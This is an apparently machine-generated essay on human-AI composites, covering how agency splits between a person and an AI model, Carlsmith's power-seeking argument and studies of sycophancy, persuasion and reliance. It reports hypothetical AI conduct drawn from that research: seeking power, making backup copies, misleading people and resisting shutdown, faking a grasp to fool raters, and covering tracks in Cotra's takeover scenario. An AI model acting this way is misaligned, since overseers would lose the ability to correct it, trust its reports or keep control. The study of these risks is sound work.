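# Human-AI composites in which a person supplies the goals and the persistence

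## How a person and a model divide the work of acting

A human-AI composite is a person and an AI model that pursue an objective together and, seen from outside, behave much like a single agent. The person supplies the goals and the persistence by deciding what to aim for and working at it until they succeed or give up. The model supplies most of the ability, such as writing code, searching the web or drafting letters. It is usually a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous body of existing text. An obedient model, which does what its user asks and pursues no aims of its own, is enough for the pair to work.

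The best-known argument that advanced AI is dangerous is that machines with goals of their own would seek power and resist correction to reach them. In a composite, the goals belong to a person. How much this reduces the danger depends on what else the person still contributes, which can differ greatly between two people using the same product.

### Four components of agency

In everyday use an agent is anything that acts to bring something about, and a tool is a thing that an agent uses to do so. People are the clearest agents, and spades are about the clearest tools. The software industry uses "agent" more narrowly, for a language model with access to functions that run code, open web pages or send messages, which it uses in a loop of many steps. (The industry calls those functions "tools" too, which doesn't help.)

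*Decomposing Agency* (2024), a LessWrong post by owencb, distinguishes four parts of the everyday notion of agency. Goals are what an agent is trying to achieve. Situational awareness is its understanding of the parts of the world that matter to those goals. Planning capacity is the ability to choose actions that further the goals, given that understanding and the available options. Implementation capacity is the ability to carry out actions. For example, someone who wants a cup of tea has a goal, knows where the kettle is, thinks of going downstairs to put it on, and has the legs to get there.

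A human being has goals, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to plan and to act, but people have always borrowed some of these from others, and owencb describes four ways of doing it. A planning advisor supplies only the planning. The person describes their situation, gets a suggestion and carries it out themselves, as people do with coaches, therapists or chatbots. A planning oracle also supplies its own understanding of the situation. One example is a doctor who runs the tests, makes the diagnosis and prescribes a treatment for the patient to follow at home. Another is a board of directors, which knows the business and makes the plans, while the firm, as a legal entity, has the goal and takes the formal actions. An agentic tool does the acting and works out the details along the way. For example, a contractor who builds a website to a brief has to know a lot about websites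 but little about why the client wants one. An autonomous agent, in this scheme, has everything except the goals, like the executor of a will or a doctor treating a patient in a coma.

These arrangements can't be ranked neatly by how much the person delegates. A chatbot that designs a whole sales campaign for its user to carry out does more of the thinking than an assistant that books restaurant tables, although only the assistant acts directly on the world. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe smart glasses that divide the work in a similar way to the chatbot. The software watches a task from the wearer's point of view, gives instructions and adjusts to the results, while the wearer does the physical work.

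Engineers had a similar list long before language models. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) uses a scheme that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, which divides automation into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The first two stages make up situational awareness, and the other two are planning and implementation. The scheme doesn't include goals, presumably because everyone assumed the operator would supply them.

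A pure composite assumes that the model has no aims of its own. People who hire a human planner worry about ulterior motives, and the same worry applies to a model. owencb thinks planning without motives is possible in principle, since anyone can work out how they would burgle their own house without wanting to burgle it. In practice, it may be hard to train a strong general-purpose planner without it acquiring some aim of its own, and some writers go further and expect useful tools to turn into agents.

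### Persistence

The four components describe how an agent gets from a situation to an action, but not what makes it go on to the next one. owencb treats a source of planning capacity as a kind of function that takes a goal and a description of the choice and returns an action that serves the goal reasonably well. Such a function stops once it has returned its answer. This gap is easy to miss in a human, because a person who wants tea in the bedroom still wants it in the kitchen, and looks for a saucepan if the kettle is broken. The gap becomes clear when a model does the planning, since a language model does nothing until a person or another program calls it with a written goal.

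The missing component is persistence, which means carrying an objective across steps, interruptions and failures until the agent reaches it or drops it. Persistence and having a goal often occur separately. Many people have spent twenty years intending to learn the piano without doing so, and a timer that restarts a backup every night keeps going without a goal.

Other accounts of agency do include persistence. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) compares seven leading definitions and finds goal-directed behaviour in all of them. Two also mention time explicitly, describing an agent as pursuing goals over multiple iterations or over an extended period. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) treat goal persistence as one of three dimensions of agency, alongside preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps its preferences from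 task to task) and independent operation (how far it proceeds without checking back). A persistent system, in their sense, keeps its goal but changes its method when the first attempt fails. Separating the dimensions is useful because a system can be both persistent and closely supervised. They suggest that developers could adjust each dimension separately, so that an agent in critical infrastructure might have high persistence and little independence. They offer the three dimensions as a starting point, and no experiments yet support the technique.

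Boddy and Joseph look for persistence inside the machine, but in a composite the person can supply it. Chai and Railton treat planning and persistence as one capacity, the capacity to form and carry out sequences of actions across time. That is natural for a single animal. But when the model plans the sequence and the person makes sure it keeps being followed, planning and persistence need separate names to show how the work is divided.

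### The loop

In a hypothetical case, the owner of a bicycle shop wants to raise sales and gives herself six weeks. She has an agent that can edit her website's code and use a web browser in her name.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the agent's work as a loop. The owner's request arrives as text. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, builds a prompt containing the request, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns some reasoning and a proposed action, such as a change to the page for winter tyres. The runtime reads the proposal, runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt. This repeats until the runtime meets a stopping condition.

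The runtime checks permission after the model proposes using a tool and before the tool runs. It can ask the owner and wait, or it can apply a rule, such as a list of tools the agent may use freely, a limit on how often it may act, or a sandbox (a closed-off environment where mistakes do no damage outside). In the standard design the model only produces text, and nothing happens to the shop until the runtime acts on that text. The runtime also controls when the agent stops, whether it retries after an error, and what it remembers. The runtime is therefore a third part of the composite, and the company that built it has settled much of how the owner and the model work together before the owner types anything.

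Whoever writes the software around a model has power over how it acts, much as whoever writes an office's procedures has power over the people who follow them. *The Cartesian Cut* argues that the same model can be dependable or erratic depending on how that software formats prompts, stores memory and handles retries. The paper also sorts designs by where control sits. In some, control sits almost wholly outside the model, with people, institutions and tight rules. In others it is mixed, as with the bicycle shop's agent. In a third kind, the model has learned to do much of the remembering and arbitrating itself, which makes it harder to constrain or audit. Even when control is kept outside the model, it can pass back through persuasion, poor advice or a user who relies on the model too much.

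The person's role is usually described with one of three terms. A human is in the loop if they approve each action before it happens, on the loop if the agent acts without asking while they watch and can step in, and out of the loop if they neither approve actions nor watch. Many products have an auto-approve setting that lets the agent act without asking. Switching it on moves the user from in the loop to on the loop, or to out of the loop if they stop watching.

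These terms fit kinds of action better than whole arrangements. The shop owner might approve every newsletter, occasionally check changes to the website and not know about the price comparisons the agent runs at night. The terms also cover only permission. She can be in the loop for every step of a plan she had no part in making, or while clicking "yes" to things she hasn't read.

### The bicycle shop in week one and week six

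In the first week, she treats the agent as something between an advisor and a contractor. She explains what she sells and who buys it, asks for ideas, picks one (better product pages) and approves each edit. Every morning she opens the laptop and decides what comes next.

By week six the pages are better, orders are up a little and she has got used to the agent. It now reads the order records and the website's visitor figures directly. It runs on a schedule every night, starting from notes it saved the night before. It drafts the week's plan, carries it out with auto-approve on and leaves her a summary, which she reads most days.

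| Component | Week one | Week six |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The owner: "raise sales" | The owner, though the agent now settles what counts as raising sales |
| Situational awareness | Mostly the owner, who describes the shop to the agent | Mostly the agent, from records and web pages; the owner still knows what is written down nowhere |
| Planning capacity | Shared: the agent suggests, the owner chooses | The agent |
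| Implementation capacity | The agent for edits she approves, the owner for everything else | The agent for anything on a screen; the owner packs the parcels |
| Persistence | The owner, who comes back each morning | Shared: the schedule restarts the work, and the owner lets it run |

In week six, the model's role is close to that of the executor of a will, except that the person whose wishes count is alive and can object. Not every user drifts into this arrangement, and some start with it.

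The top row of the table has changed least on paper and deserves the most suspicion. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply-chain software, describes the same movement in levels. The human owns the goal at every level, but the agent takes over first executing tasks, then forming them, then breaking the goal into sub-goals and finally, at the top two levels, interpreting the goal. The framework classifies systems and doesn't show that real ones climb the levels in order. It does identify where the human's ownership weakens, which is when the agent interprets the goal. "Raise sales" could mean more orders, more revenue or more profit, and a standing discount on inner tubes helps increase orders but may well reduce profit. If the agent picks the meaning, the owner still has a goal but may no longer know which one the shop is pursuing.

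The planning row changes less visibly, through the number of small decisions involved. *The declining potential for agency with LLMs* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes Ethan Mollick, who writes about working with AI, on a map he had a model make. The model made hundreds of minor judgements "without me understanding the choices or having a chance to weigh in". The product didn't show him the details, and he thought the process was too long to be worth following anyway. This is one experienced user's impression, but he was paying attention, and a bicycle shop owner with parcels to pack would probably notice less.

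### Whether the model is a tool

Some people would object to calling any of this shared agency. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, holds that an agent must act with forethought and intention and must monitor and reflect on its own conduct, which machines can't do at present. She thinks people who speak of humans and machines "collaborating" misunderstand what kind of thing a machine is, because collaboration needs parties of similar standing. In her view AI is an advanced tool and should stay one, under human control and serving human purposes. She cites an early version of this idea from J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined people setting the goals and judging the results while computers did the routine work, but who admitted that the humans might end up in the loop mainly to serve the machines.

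Chai and Railton instead treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning over time, learning, and doing all this independently. A system can have each capacity to a different degree. A sponge larva swimming towards the light and a robot vacuum cleaner both score low, but Chai and Railton see little reason not to call them agents as long as one keeps their limits in mind. Today's AI agents score higher, although for now people still set most of their final goals and leave them the sub-goals and plans. On this account, a group made up of agents can also be an agent itself.

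Others attribute agency to the whole system. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues that interactions among fairly simple tool-using models, people and their surroundings can produce more agency than any one model has. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, think a person coupled to a language model can produce something closer to forming an intention than to using an instrument, and that no earlier technology came as close to this.

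The two camps disagree less about composites than it seems. A firm acts through its board, though nobody supposes that the firm itself has a mind, and a shop owner and her software can likewise behave as one agent even if only she has intentions. Margaryan's preferred picture, a person using a tool to reach their own goals, already contains an agent. Her view also has the advantage of making a human clearly answerable when something goes wrong. Its weakness is that it assumes the person is directing the tool. The shop owner did direct the software in week one, but by week six she directs it only in the sense that she could if she looked, and the forethought that was supposed to distinguish the human's part comes mostly from the software.

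The degree view handles week six better but has an awkward consequence of its own. If the five components can be split between a person and a model and still make up an agent, then a claim about how goal-directed systems tend to behave could be false of the obedient model and of the shop owner on her own, but true of the two together.

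## The argument that AI agents are dangerous, applied to a person with a model

The agentic risk argument, the familiar case for fearing machines with goals of their own, centres on the claim that a capable system with almost any goal will try to gain power. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, working for the foundation Open Philanthropy, laid the argument out more explicitly than most in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which splits it into six premises and attaches a rough probability to each. In April 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised this to more than 10 per cent.

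### Carlsmith's argument

The six premises describe a sequence of events. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion; that make and carry out plans to pursue objectives; and that model the world well enough to represent how gaining power would affect those objectives. People have strong incentives to build such systems. It turns out to be much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look good enough to deploy. Some of those systems do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The problem grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

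Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, restates these premises as free-standing claims, but in Carlsmith's version each one assumes those before it, so a change to an early premise affects all the later ones. Some of them are about developers and markets. The part that concerns the system itself comes down to five claims:

1. The system is highly capable.
2. It plans towards goals over long periods.
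3. Its goals diverge from ours.
4. Such goals give it reason to gain power and avoid correction.
5. It succeeds against the people who resist.

The phrase "long periods" adds slightly to Carlsmith's definition of planning, which also covers a system that plans a single short task and has no objective until someone gives it one. But he thinks the most dangerous systems are those with long-term objectives, because they have time to gain and use power and can benefit later from a temporary sacrifice, such as behaving well until deployment.

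The argument depends mostly on the fourth claim, which Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence. He defines power roughly as whatever helps a wide variety of agents achieve a wide variety of aims, so almost by definition an agent with a goal has some reason to want power. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he lists several instrumental goals, things worth having for almost any final aim: continuing to exist, keeping one's objectives unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources.

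He also describes a small demonstration in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith cautions that the environment was very simple and that it isn't clear how much planning the players did.

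Power-seeking separates this risk from ordinary accidents. An AI running an electricity grid might cut off one of two towns during certain storms because its objectives are flawed. This would do real harm, but engineers could correct it because the system wouldn't be working against them. A system that hacked into other computers for extra capacity, or resisted being taken off the grid, would be much harder to deal with. Carlsmith treats whether flawed goals lead to power-seeking as an empirical question. He can imagine a system that plans cleverly to achieve a flawed goal without ever considering seizing power. Training might even produce such systems, but he suspects this would be "a delicate dance".

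### Whether capable AI needs goals

A composite depends on an obedient model, so it matters whether models acquire goals of their own as they become more capable. One argument that they do comes from decision theory. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with and less money. Coherence arguments generalise from cases like this to show that an agent can avoid such losses only by acting as if it were maximising a utility function, which is a score for how good each outcome is. It then seems easy to conclude that a superintelligent machine would maximise something over the whole future, and that people would be in its way.

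In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah rejects this step. He recalls that much of what he read on entering the field assumed that a superintelligent agent must maximise some utility function over the long term, and that the assumption was hard to question because people rarely stated it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* sets out his objection. Whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks exactly that history of behaviour above every other, so coherence arguments exclude no behaviour, including behaviour without a goal. A commenter on Shah's piece suggested that even a screwdriver could count as a maximiser if the utility function gave the highest score to passing on the force applied to it.

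The objection's logic is hard to fault, and the replies mostly don't dispute it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the objection as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the arguments may still discourage behaviour that they permit. On this view, the pressure on a half-coherent system is real, even if no theorem establishes where the system ends up.

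Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, later questioned how strong that pressure is. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she imagines a creature that ranks apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears and pears above apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and sets them equal to pears, but is still as incoherent as before. She thinks such failures are probably rarer than improvements, but nobody has measured how fast real systems become more coherent, or how coherent they would have to be before they were dangerous.

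Shah expects that superintelligent systems would probably pursue goals by default, because goal-directed systems are economically useful. He argues that this isn't inevitable and that researchers should look for alternatives, but he doesn't claim to know how to build them. Grace is less sure that buyers will want goal-directed systems. If zealous maximisers tend to produce side effects that their owners dislike, buyers will choose something tamer, much as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

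In a 2019 report, the engineer Eric Drexler challenged the same assumption by describing a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many specialised systems each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a component. Together they could provide what people want from a superintelligent agent, though none would have a general aim in the world. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously because specialisation has benefits, many tasks don't seem to need planning, and he thinks people have a poor record of guessing which human abilities a machine will need for a given job.

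However, he shows how bounded services can add up to an agent. Suppose a company wants to automate its chief executive's job. One system predicts what a plan would do to long-term earnings, another generates plans that score well on that prediction, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks for other systems. No single system has the goal of raising earnings, but together they plan to raise them. People could do some of these jobs, including the oversight, and Carlsmith thinks this could be a useful check. But he expects pressure to replace these people as the machines get faster, which Drexler disputes.

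The same thing happens when a person replaces some of the services. Grace explains that people want goal-directed AI because it saves somebody the work of looking at an objective and deciding what it requires. A system without goals might do almost the same thinking, but a person would have to decide what to ask it for, and the person and the system together would then be goal-directed again. Shah and Drexler could therefore be right about models while the agentic risk argument still held for people using them.

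Relying on people is also risky. Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's post, was about equally pessimistic about AI with goals and AI without them. He argued that real humans might become corrupted, or fail in some other way, before they could hand difficult choices to wiser versions of themselves, and that an AI with its own fixed aim of deferring to those idealised humans could recover from this. Shah agreed that it might, and that it wasn't clear an AI without goals could.

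Another exchange was about machines that try to work out what a person wants and then provide it, which is close to what an obedient model does. Shah places them awkwardly between having goals and not having them, because they act on a goal that comes from someone else. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, asked how anyone could be sure such a machine had learned "the human gets what they want" and not something close to it. Shah thought this a reasonable worry. The machine has to infer preferences from behaviour, the inference will quite likely be inaccurate, and the result could be catastrophic. The assumption that a model is obedient may therefore be false.

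### The premises applied to a composite

Carlsmith's definitions mostly exclude composites. He counts nations, corporations and parent-teacher organisations as human because people are a central part of them, though he adds that human systems aren't necessarily harmless. But he also observes that if a person's step does nothing to constrain the whole system, it may not matter whether a person or a machine performs it. A composite can fall anywhere between these two cases.

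The pair has the model's ability, minus whatever is lost when the person and the model work together. For example, the bicycle shop owner might forget to mention that half her customers are students, misread a summary, or leave a good proposal until after lunch. The size of this loss is an empirical question, and Grace suspects it may be small for large, slow tasks. If it is small, a model that outperforms the best humans lets its user outperform them too.

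A person with a model can plan over long periods as long as the person wants something and keeps coming back for it. Carlsmith's standard example of planning is a person arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco. He considers making AI safer by building systems with only short-term objectives, since these have less reason to deceive people or hoard resources for later. Much of that benefit disappears in a composite. A model may look no further than today's request, but if its user returns each morning with the next one, the pair is working over the user's time horizon. This follows if the person has a long-term goal and sticks to it, but whether people do stick to their goals is an empirical question. Grace notes that people have goals for years ahead but rarely for a century.

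In Carlsmith's argument, the machine's objectives depart from what its designers intended. An obedient model has no objectives that could depart in this way, so the conflict is between the user and everyone else. Carlsmith's example shows that alignment with one person guarantees little. If Bob cares only about making paperclips and builds a machine, Fred, that also maximises paperclips, then Fred is fully aligned with Bob.

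This makes the third premise easier to defend in one respect, because nobody needs a theory of how training goes wrong to show that people want incompatible things. It also makes the premise milder. Grace points out that societies keep most ill-intentioned people from doing anything very bad by making it not worth their while. These incentives also work on a composite, because it contains a person who fears prison or values a good reputation.

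A composite can also pursue something other than what its user wants. Carlsmith describes a system that was trained on human feedback to grasp an object, but learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to the person to be holding it. People's ratings are a good guide to what they want only as long as they can see and understand what they are rating.

An agent with goals has reasons to gain power, whether it is a person or a machine. One objection to Carlsmith is that most people plan and have goals but aren't especially hungry for power. He replies that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but nearly everyone would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People hold back partly because their abilities are similar to their peers' and their time is short, and partly because of law and conscience. A capable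 model loosens the limits of ability and time, but not those of law and conscience. So an ambitious user has much the same instrumental reasons to seek power as an ambitious machine. How many users act on those reasons, and how much further they go with a model's help, are empirical questions.

The part of the argument about correction changes most. Carlsmith lists ways a power-seeking system might avoid correction, such as making backup copies of itself, misleading people about its goals or resisting attempts to shut it off. By definition, an obedient model does none of this to its own user, so the shop owner can end the composite by closing her laptop and cancelling the nightly schedule.

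A person's ability to stop an AI agent protects her more than it protects other people. She wants the work done, so she has reason to stop mistakes and side effects that bother her, but much less reason to stop harm to others that she has already accepted. If a regulator or a rival tries to correct the agent, she may well resist, and the model will help her unless the company that runs it steps in. Even for her own purposes, being able to stop the agent is useful only if she notices in time that something is wrong.

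The remaining question is whether a composite could succeed against resistance. Carlsmith stresses that success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as on ability, and a composite's opponents may have models too. The police can also arrest the person, whereas an AI system could copy itself onto an unknown number of computers. Even if a composite did win, Carlsmith's conclusion would not follow. He is concerned with practically all humans losing power to artificial systems, and here at least one human would have kept it, though most people could still lose power to a few.

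Definitions settle only part of this. The rest depends on answers to questions about people:

- Are the goals still the user's own after months of working with a model?
- Does the user understand plans that the model made?
- Who or what keeps the work going when the user's attention lapses?
- Do people who approve actions examine them first?
- How often do users let an agent act without asking?
- Does competition punish those who take the time to decide for themselves?
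- Do laws and military rules that require a human produce one who can really intervene?
- What can someone with bad intentions achieve with an obedient model?
- Can many users, each doing something harmless, cause harm together?

### Three cases

The argument fails for the bicycle shop. The agent may well write better code than anyone the owner could afford to hire, and her goals do conflict with those of the shop across town. More money and a higher place in search results would also help her, so she has some use for power, but only a tiny amount is worth seeking. Grace makes the same point about her own life. Taking over the universe would, all things equal, help her find romance, but it would be so difficult and take so many resources that the idea is laughable. The worst likely outcome for the shop resembles the fault in the electricity grid, such as a discount that loses money for a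 month until the owner looks at the accounts.

This result comes less from the model's obedience than from the owner's modest goal and six-week deadline. An owner with the same model, twenty years and a wish to control the whole country's bicycle trade would have reasons to buy up suppliers, lobby ministers and keep things from the competition authority, and the model would help with all of it.

A general staff, the body of officers who turn a government's aims into military plans, is a harder case because it satisfies most of the premises without any AI. It is better at strategy than any individual, plans years ahead, has aims that conflict with those of other states, seeks resources and advantage as part of its job, and tries hard not to be stopped by the enemy. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* lists as an open problem that the argument seems to apply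 equally to human groups such as corporations. Anyone who believes the argument has to explain why such groups haven't already ended humanity.

Grace considers three possible explanations: groups consist of people, who can restrain them to some extent; groups aren't smart enough; or they aren't coherent enough. Carlsmith similarly answers that human abilities limit human organisations, and human values guide them, in ways that would not apply to a fully non-human corporation.

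Now suppose a model drafts the staff's plans. The limit on intelligence loosens. The limit on coherence may loosen too, because one model can keep the plans for supply, intelligence and operations consistent, which rival departments seldom manage. Whether human values still guide the staff depends on how many officers remain and what work they do. An officer who works through a plan can object to it or refuse to carry it out, but one who only forwards the model's draft is unlikely to do either. The government can still order the staff to stop, as the shop owner can stop her agent, but stopping during a war may mean losing it. The argument therefore has some force for the general staff, and more as officers do less of the thinking.

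The third case is a man who asks his model each morning what to do about his job, his savings and his family, and then does whatever it suggests. He seems to supply everything a person is supposed to supply in a composite. He has the goals, since it is his life; he comes back every day; and nothing happens unless he does it. Yet he constrains nothing, so by Carlsmith's reasoning a machine could replace him without making much difference. The model's inability to act directly is no safeguard either, because Carlsmith's definition of a planner includes systems that can only answer questions.

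If the model is truly obedient, the pair will probably drift into pursuing aims that nobody chose, because the man has only a vague idea of what he wants and the model's suggestions fill in the rest. If the model does have aims of its own, the original argument applies almost unchanged, with the man carrying out those aims. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher on AI risk, described the same situation for a whole society in 2023, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes. In her scenario, AI advisers and employees make the important business, government and military decisions, and people do little "other than rubber-stamping them". If those systems had their own ends, she wrote, they could easily lie, divert resources, cover their tracks and eventually take control. The man could stop at any time, as the shop owner could, but he would need a reason to, and he gets most of his reasons from the model.

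## How a model can change what its user wants

An obedient model takes its aims from its user, so anything that changes what the user wants also changes what the pair pursues. The pair will have trouble noticing this, because the person who would normally correct a mistake is the one who has changed. The bicycle shop owner started with the goal "raise sales". After some months of following her agent's weekly plans, she may want an online business with a small shop attached, and she will probably think this was her own idea.

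It may well be good for a model to change what its user wants. People often change their minds because of advice, and nobody thinks they should stop. The change matters most when it affects what Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, calls higher-order goals, which a person chooses consciously, reconsiders now and then, and can reach only by coordinating what they do over time. Typical examples are health, a career and close relationships. An opinion about rail fares or a desire for a doughnut isn't a goal in this sense. But an opinion can change within a quarter of an hour, which makes it much easier to study than a goal that somebody holds for years.

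### Options and drafts

The least visible way for advice to change a person is through the list of options. When the shop owner asks how to raise sales, the model might suggest better product pages, a newsletter, paid advertising and a loyalty discount. She picks one, and the decision feels like hers, which in a sense it is. But evening repair classes, which she might have enjoyed more than any of the four, weren't on the list. The order matters as well if she reads the first suggestion carefully and skims the rest. Neither effect requires a false statement, or any aim on the model's part. How far they change her depends on how many ideas she still brings herself, and since she ran a bicycle shop before she had a model, she probably has some. (If the same model gives the same list to every bicycle shop in the country, the combined effect is a separate problem.)

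A draft has a similar effect, because it contains a position before the person has worked one out, and keeping it takes less effort than rewriting it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe someone who values a forest that a local development would clear. Short of time, this person asks a model to write a comment for the public consultation, and the comment doesn't reflect their real position. Only the action is wrong, since their beliefs and values are intact. But those could change too if they later read the comment and took it as a record of what they thought.

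The same study is the largest so far of how such things happen in real use. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their team analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Anthropic's consumer website. To protect privacy, Claude models sorted and summarised the conversations. The team calls a conversation disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in keeping with their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone's values were, so they mostly rated the potential for each kind of harm, from none to severe.

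Where the risk concerned actions, the most common pattern was that people asked what to say to a partner, an ex or an employer, and the model wrote it for them word for word. They often answered "perfect" and appeared to send it. Some came back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about one in 5,500.

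That figure is probably too low, as the researchers point out, because most people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot. The method also misses people whose values were changed by the advice, since they would have nothing to regret. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but they warn against taking this as evidence that none occurred.

### Agreement and flattery

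Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It can change a user's aims even though it follows the user's lead. A person's aims usually have to withstand objections from other people, and a model that always agrees removes part of that test.

Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations. In these conversations the model seldom invented things. More often it emphatically confirmed a suspicion the user already had, for example that colleagues were spying on them. The user then built on the confirmation and asked again. Most such conversations became more extreme as they went on. Conversations about right and wrong tended not to. In those, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong, and the model judged partners and relatives it knew only from the user's account.

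The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, against less than 1 per cent in software development. The shop owner's work on her website is therefore in one of the lower-risk subjects, and the man who asks his model what to do about his family is in one of the higher-risk ones. These percentages are less certain than the size of the sample suggests. When the team compared the model's ratings with human ones, more than 95 per cent were within one level, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level difference between mild and moderate changes whether a conversation counts towards the 8 per cent.

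Unlike transcripts, experiments can test whether flattery causes a change in users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who received sycophantic advice about a conflict became less willing to repair it. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to use it again. The effect appeared across a broad population, not just among vulnerable people. It may have occurred because the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, though the researchers tested this explanation only in an exploratory analysis. The study measured participants' stated intentions soon after the advice, so some may still have apologised later.

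### Persuasion

Persuasion can lead a person to new views, rather than strengthening existing ones as flattery does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

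The human opponents included ordinary members of the public, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. A separate experiment used professional canvassers.

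| Persuader | Number | Shift in opinion compared with the neutral chat (points) | Lead of the AI models over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very closely.

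A fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking to a model or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to the model gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to the fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

In September 2026 the team contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions a second time, five to ten months after the conversation. In this group, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

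A single conversation with a model has a small but lasting effect on an opinion. We can infer little from this about whether a model can change someone's goals. Participants didn't have to rearrange their lives around their views on British policy, and giving 21 pence more to a children's charity is a much smaller commitment than devoting a career to it. The experts in these experiments were persuaders, and the people they tried to persuade were online survey participants, so the results don't show how easily a model could change an expert's mind about the expert's own subject. The closest evidence is that the models' lead was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0.

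These experiments differ from a composite in two other ways, one of which suggests a weaker effect in the composite and the other a stronger one. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, whereas an obedient model that helps with a bicycle shop has no such instruction unless the company that runs the model, or someone who pays that company, has added one. But the participants talked to a model for a quarter of an hour, and the shop owner talks to hers every day. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, since most of the effect fades, its consequences outside the laboratory may depend on how often people have such conversations. An effect that mostly fades within months may not fade if daily conversations renew it, but the experiments didn't test this.

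### Reliance over months

Sharma and colleagues describe users who consulted a model on nearly every decision, even whether to shower or eat first, avoided other sources of help and became distressed at the thought of running out of messages. Conversations in which users relied more on the model had higher rates of potential disempowerment and more often showed signs that it had actually happened. This is a correlation, and distress could well cause both the reliance and the disempowerment, since a person in crisis is likely to rely on whatever help is available and to make decisions they regret.

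Depending on a machine is not a loss in itself. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite receiver still gets where they want to go. Patients defer to doctors, and this is usually sensible. The loss that concerns them is of the abilities a person needs to see the situation accurately, to work out what matters to them and to act on it. A user who no longer practises these has nothing with which to check the model's next suggestion. (The same trust affects whether people check an agent's actions before approving them.)

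Small changes can also compound without any further persuasion. Suppose the shop owner follows a suggestion to concentrate on online sales, although on reflection she cares more about the workshop. She moves the workbench to make room for parcels and lets the mechanic go. When she next asks for advice, she owns a shop without a workshop, and the model reasonably gives advice for that kind of shop. By the following year, restoring the workshop would be expensive, and she may no longer want it.

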